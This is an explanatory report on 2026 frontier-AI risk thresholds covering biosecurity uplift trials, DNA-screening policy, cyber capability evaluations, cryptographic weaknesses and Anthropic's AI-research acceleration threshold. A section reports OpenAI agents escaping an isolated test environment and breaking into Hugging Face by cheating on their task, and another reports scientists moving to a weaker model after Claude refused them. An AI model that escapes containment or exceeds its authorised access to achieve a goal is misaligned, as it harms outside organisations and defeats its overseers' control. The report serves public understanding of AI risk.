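The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model answers expert-written questions. In the trial, beginners had to know what to ask and then recognise wrong answers. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

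The gap between a model's knowledge and what users can get from it also appears in work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study of eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

The models also made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one of the harder tasks. In the original analysis, 56 participants seemed to have chosen suitable materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor hand skills had stopped the rest. But many had requested several items and used the wrong ones in their final attempt. By the new count, only 29 began the practical work with a plan that could have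 succeeded, which puts the success rate among them at 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

This affects what to expect from newer models, because better advice can fix a planning error more easily than it can fix clumsy technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. The 41% is an upper estimate, though, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, and some of the others would have failed at the practical stage anyway.

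A trial that counts only how many people finish a long process can also miss an improvement at each step. Suppose a job has five steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of getting through each. About 3% of beginners will finish. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60%, about 8% will finish. With 75 people in each group, roughly two would finish without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily go undetected.

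The trial's participants also did not quite match the people the threshold describes. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, and about half came from outside the biological sciences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with university-level training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience gives weak protection. They work at SecureBio, which helped create the virology test. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, went further, concluding that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial's results are hard to reconcile with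 the strongest reading of that claim, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

The evidence suggests that those models help novices modestly, but how much current models help is uncertain. More frequent trials would reduce that uncertainty. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it ran, according to the METR post by one of the trial's leaders. The post proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do.

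### Help for experts and states

Anthropic does not think any of its released models has reached CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. In November, the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 after an exercise with 32 participants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Half worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, and half on one about rare earths. Twenty-seven said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

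However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of minor changes to existing work. An expert team would save time with such a model but still need its own judgement. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, but objects that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed it. He also criticises an August 2026 revision of CB-2 for counting only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and ignoring other ways it might make a new weapon possible (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

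Requests from trained scientists are also harder to judge. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One group, which had links to a military research institute, tried a different model with weaker safeguards after Claude refused its request.

The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder that the cases do not establish a link to any state weapons programme. The pathogens involved are current threats to public health, and armed forces study disease to protect their own troops. Anthropic says of its own safeguards that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Blocking a whole subject will stop many legitimate scientists, but a filter for bad intent can miss an attacker who conceals it.

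### What governments had in place

The safeguards described so far came from companies. Public institutions can also act at later stages, for instance when someone orders synthetic DNA. Providers can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate purpose. The specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey estimated that mandatory screening, combined with safeguards on AI models, would lower the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, close to its original level.

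Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a much older idea than the current AI models. The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and many large providers already screened orders. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding, due to apply a year later. It would not have covered privately funded private buyers. In May 2025, the same month that Anthropic activated its safeguards, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement.

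| Measure | Legal status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US framework for DNA screening | Condition of federal funding, then sent back for revision | April 2024; revision ordered May 2025 |
| UK guidance on DNA screening | Voluntary | October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act, with screening duties | Proposed law | December 2025 |
| US and UK government testing of models | By agreement with companies | UK institute founded 2023; first US agreements August 2024 |
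| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks | Duty from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Adopted, but needs an annex and 60 ratifications to take effect | May 2025 |

In 2026, campaigners were still asking for a mandate, in an open letter that *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on a set of tasks that included evading screening, so a mandate based on today's methods could soon be out of date and would need regular updating.

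Governments had begun testing models before the threshold was crossed, but mostly without legal force. The British and American institutes could test a model if its developer agreed, but neither could block a release. In remarks from September 2026 quoted by Gounder, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said no US government policy required developers to evaluate frontier models for biological risks at the level of national security. The EU did impose a duty on developers three months after Claude Opus 4 came out, but the European Commission could not enforce it for another year.

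Vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance limit the harm from an outbreak whatever its cause, but they take years to build. Amended international health regulations that took effect in September 2025 require countries to strengthen their capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, but the United States rejected them. That August, the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, which are among the fastest to adapt to a new pathogen. Gounder reports that a new agreement on biodefence and pandemic preparedness could give the Pentagon as much as $2 billion that now belongs to the National Institutes of Health. The transfer may add some capacity or only change who controls it.

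## Cyberattacks and code-breaking

Most companies set their cyber thresholds at the point where a model could either significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or complete an attack from start to finish by itself. The Frontier Model Forum found this when it compared the policies of six members as of January 2026.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's developers don't know about. Nearly every company treats the discovery of such exploits as a major step.

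| Company | What a model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network unaided, exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them, or enable fraud that does widespread economic damage |
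| Microsoft (High) | Give someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly destructive attacks |
| OpenAI (High) | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Without human help, develop zero-day exploits of all severities in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets |

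Anthropic, the sixth company, then described an ability to significantly enhance or automate destructive attacks, but its current policy has no cyber threshold.

As in biology, nobody has put a number on "significant" help. The companies also have not agreed on what counts as a well-defended target. Most of the thresholds concern unskilled attackers, and the policies generally do not discuss how state hacking groups might use a model, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum leaves open how to count small amounts of help given to many attackers, a question that became practical in autumn 2026.

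### Telling attack from defence

A security team searches its own software for flaws much as an attacker does, and may type the same request into the same model. Finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting it and repairing it. Even writing an exploit has a defensive use, since a working one proves the flaw is real and worth fixing.

An AI company can block a few topics in virology with only a modest effect on most users. Blocking all searches for software flaws would take a valuable tool away from the people who protect hospitals and banks. Cyber safeguards therefore depend heavily on checking who is asking, and developers have to weigh the benefit to defenders when they judge a model's risk. Whether a release makes people safer depends on whether defenders can fix flaws before attackers use them, which developers can't determine by testing the model alone.

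### OpenAI's first High rating

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold for cyberattack, but said it expected models to cross it "in the near future". On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past attacks that did severe harm all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI has a test for each. In "capture the flag" challenges, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In CVE-Bench, it must find and exploit real flaws in web applications, and in Cyber Range, it must carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required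 level on all three tests.

OpenAI still had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. It considers good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient, because the simulated networks have no defenders and are less cluttered than real ones. It applied the High safeguards, as it had for biology the year before, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

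The improvement that changed OpenAI's decision may have been small. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, too inconsistent for a High rating, but that model scored 87% on the consistency test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts. The date on which the threshold was crossed therefore depends a good deal on where OpenAI had set its cut-offs.

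OpenAI calls the safeguards its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date" (Fortune, 2026). According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and uses classifiers to look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Defenders can apply for trusted access. OpenAI confirmed its first Critical rating, for Astra, on 1 September, less than seven months after its first High rating.

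### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took a stronger precaution in April by keeping Claude Mythos Preview off general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

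In the preceding weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic worried less about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to turn them into exploits and combine these into complete attacks, as *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains. Anthropic measured the change in this ability using Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One of its tests simulates a 32-step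 attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 181 | Claude Opus 4.6: 2 in several hundred attempts |
| Expert-level capture-the-flag tasks | 73% solved | No model could solve one before April 2025 |
| Simulated 32-step attack, completed | 3 of 10 attempts | No earlier model had completed it |
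| Simulated 32-step attack, average progress | 22 steps | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 steps |

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended corporate networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, although it got stuck on the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial equipment. According to The Decoder, a later version completed the simulated corporate attack in six of ten attempts and also completed the industrial simulation. The institute then had no harder simulation for measuring further progress.

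Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. However, the widest measured gap between models is in exploiting vulnerabilities, which his objection doesn't address. On ExploitGym, an academic test with 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, while most other models succeeded on fewer than 15.

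GPT-5.5's score supports a different objection, that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was not unique for long. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 by 11 June, when Epoch AI was writing. On those measures, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of at most about two months.

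Anthropic had explained the restriction by what it saw in the model, without citing a threshold in its policy. A company can evidently take a costly precaution without promising one in advance, but outsiders then have no published condition for when it should begin or end. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. In October, the company introduced three levels of access for eligible security professionals.

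### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Restricting a model's release does not prevent harm the model causes during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full cyber ability.

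Hugging Face was the main outside victim. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before it knew which model the attacker had used, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

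Many headlines called the agents "rogue", a word that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected in an interview for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He said that the system did what its developers asked, but did it by cheating. OpenAI likewise described the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. The distinction between going rogue and cheating on an assigned task matters for working out how to train such models, but it made little difference to Hugging Face.

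The break-in also gave evidence that simulations could not, because Hugging Face is a working company with people monitoring its network. They detected the attack, but the agents still breached some of the company's systems.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. The company concluded that its product guardrails would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it was not using them during development, when the harm occurred. It also had some warning, as in May agents had communicated with one another in ways their developers did not expect, and in early July they had caused an outage.

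Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and also Anthropic, which had disclosed a similar incident. Willison thinks the incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to the best models is hurting efforts to secure software.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Government warnings became more urgent through the year. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said of AI's effect on cyberattack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had seen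 far more vulnerabilities come to light but no matching rise in their exploitation.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two statements are compatible if the attackers were mostly using older weaknesses, as the agency's account suggests. According to that account, as described in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers took software that security teams had built to test their own defences and ran it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools work faster than a human attacker, search exhaustively and cost little to run on many targets at once. They are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect.

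One such tool was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using the tool.

Figures from Japan suggest how large the rise may be. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes those that did not, so it is stronger evidence that breaches increased than that AI caused the increase.

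According to Newsweek (2026), the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. About a month earlier, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* had forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Targeting infrastructure does not necessarily mean disrupting it, but two years now looks like an overestimate.

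The NCSC nonetheless says that the attackers exploited no novel weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The agency wrote that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good security practice. This includes installing updates promptly, controlling who has access to what, and keeping logs that reveal an intruder.

So the autumn attacks did not require a model that had crossed a High threshold. Expected harm is attempts × chance of success × average harm, and AI seems to have raised mainly the number of attempts. Someone who attacks 100 organisations by hand with a 2% success rate breaks into two. If software lets the same person attack 2,000 at the same success rate, they break into 40. OpenAI's definition of High mentions obstacles to scaling up attacks, but a company's safeguards cannot stop an attacker who runs an open model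 on their own computer.

The agency's reassurance also depends on organisations doing what it has long advised. Horne blamed weaknesses that people had "tolerated for far too long". An exposed password that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, so organisations have much less time to correct mistakes. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. By December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argued that progress in frontier models changed the risk for every organisation.

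### Flaws take longer to fix than to find

Defenders with access to a strong model can find flaws before attackers do, but this helps only once someone fixes them. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, records the May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

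| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of patches rose more than sixfold, yet the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over those roughly five months. At that rate, the reported flaws alone would take nearly four years to clear, and most of the possible flaws had not yet reached a maintainer. Anthropic says independent human checking is the slowest step. Outside firms had checked 6,376 possible flaws by November and judged 94% of those valid. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that check, some at the maintainers' request, so those reports may include false alarms.

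The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and some valid reports concern code that attackers can't normally reach. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity, who works for a security company, also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches when its detailed ledger listed 202. These discrepancies make the exact totals less reliable, but Garrity agrees that checking and fixing flaws still depends on human work.

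Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design the fixes. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already coping with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Maintainers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand in one month in the autumn. AI can evidently speed up fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them, at least for organizations with the staff and authority to use it.

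Publishing a patch also endangers anyone who does not install it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it repairs. They call the delay before installation the "patch gap". Software developers traditionally wait about 45 days after releasing a patch before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. That wait is less useful if a model can work out the flaw from the patch. According to The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems.

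### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects messages, payments and software updates from anyone without the right key. The three leading frameworks do not list code-breaking as a separate domain, and none of the six companies' thresholds in the Forum's comparison mentions it. The comparison covers only thresholds that the companies broadly share, so an individual company could have had its own threshold for code-breaking. Developers already test for this ability. The Forum lists breaking encryption among the abilities that evaluations of vulnerability discovery may cover, and OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests have a cryptography category. But a high score would count only as evidence about cyberattack capability in general.

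Encryption can fail because a program applies a sound method incorrectly or because the method itself is weak, and the second problem takes much longer to fix. Mythos Preview found a flaw of the first kind in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. The maintainers corrected the program, and the underlying method remained safe. A weak method makes even the programs that use it correctly vulnerable, and fixing that requires agreeing on a new method and moving everyone to it.

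In December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

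The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Independent cryptographers can do little to check that judgement while the details remain restricted. Secrecy is sensible for a flaw that others are unlikely to find soon, but the record of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview suggests that a rival's model can catch up within months.

Replacing a cryptographic standard can take more than 20 years. In 2005, researchers showed that SHA-1, a method that programs used to check that files and certificates were genuine, was weaker than its designers had intended. Researchers publicly demonstrated a full attack in 2017, and the US standards agency, NIST, has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for phasing it out. Preparing for quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption, is on a similar schedule. NIST called for new methods in 2016 and published the first standards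 in 2024. In 2025, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave British organisations until 2035 to finish moving to the new methods.

If the new weaknesses affect only methods that organisations are already replacing, governments could bring forward the deadlines for replacing them. A weakness in one of the replacements would be harder to fix, since cryptographers might have to choose another method before anyone could start installing it. In either case, a new standard would not protect messages already intercepted and stored, because anyone holding copies could still use the weakness in the old method to read them.

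## AI speeding up AI research

If AI doubled the pace of AI research, models would reach every other threshold sooner. Officials drafting DNA-screening rules or replacing encryption standards would have half the time they had planned on. Anthropic therefore set a separate threshold for AI research, and in November 2026 it declared that the threshold had been met.

Anthropic defines the threshold as AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, it tests models only on AI research, where it thinks their abilities are probably strongest and easiest to assess. It also reasons that fast enough progress in AI would quickly produce the same threats in the other fields.

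### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic's models would meet the threshold if they could take over the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

The other way is for progress itself to speed up dramatically. Anthropic counts this as having happened when three conditions hold:

- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.
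- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute triples in an ordinary year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a company progressing at double the rate would make that gain in one year. If its compute still only tripled, its methods would have to make each unit 27 times as effective, rather than three times.

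No test of a single model can show whether AI has sped up AI research enough to cross a threshold. Testers can give a model a virology exam, but they can't rerun an AI company's past year without AI to see how fast its research would have gone. Anthropic concedes that its threshold for this "has proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July.

The word "expects" matters because benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them. If a company needs six months of results to confirm that its pace has doubled, it will have made a year's progress at the old pace by the time it is sure. A forecast lets the company act sooner, but outsiders then have to trust the forecast.

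### From a "very low" risk to a declared crossing

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that it had found in earlier research how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

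The more important criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could automate all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case also relied on unpublished evidence, such as internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

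Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It had to judge the pace of research from other indicators, which it said publicly pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2".

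METR also read the private version of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

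"Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the factor were only 1.1. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers who had worked on the question, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed it.

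The next public statements came in documents for investors. On 26 October, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which must describe the risks of the business. Zinner compared the original with two later amendments.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
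| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

The last two positions are compatible, because the system card assesses one model and the amendment concerns the pace of the company's research. According to the card, Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, so the company met the threshold through acceleration. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The second amendment also dropped a sentence stating that Anthropic had not designated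 any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence came out between the two amendments. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on headcount, AI use and computing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR calls its access unprecedented and says it included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

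*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that donations fund METR. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) records other limits on METR's independence. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

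Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
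| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, which at its low end shows hardly any acceleration, comes mostly from assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. On a test of 100 tasks, a slightly better model may suddenly solve most of them if they are nearly equal in difficulty, but gain only a few points if they range evenly from easy to hard. Analysts must assume some spread of difficulty to turn scores into a measure of ability, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

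METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger.

The shape of the trend is also debatable. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and no other change in pace. That reading fails once unreleased models are included, which raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), a LessWrong commenter, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. A company can get such a jump by introducing a larger class of model, and the gain may not repeat.

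Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to performance on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from index scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times what OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times what Google found. Naam also argues that the gap is growing. These findings don't contradict METR's estimate, which concerns well-specified tasks at a different company, but they weaken any inference from a doubling on the index to a doubling in useful ability.

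### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now tried far more.

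So far, AI has mostly helped people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described "signs of life".

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

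That reason is stronger here than for most corporate secrets, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research could cause the risk the threshold is meant to detect. But readers are left with only the index, whose results range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Anyone more confident of a doubling than that range supports is relying on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR says this reliance is greater than ideal.

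### Whether a doubling on the index meets the definition

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She thinks the published findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by early November (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.

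Anthropic's definition also compares the pace of progress with the pace the company would expect today without significant help from AI. METR's central guesses fall short of a doubling on that measure. If progress is twice the old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the rate to 1.2 times its old level. AI would therefore have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at about 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

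The October estimate of 1.7 is uncertain enough that the true factor could easily be above 2. Still, the estimate may help explain why Anthropic relied on its expectations for future models instead of saying it had already observed a doubling. If AI's contribution is growing, the factor could soon reach 2.

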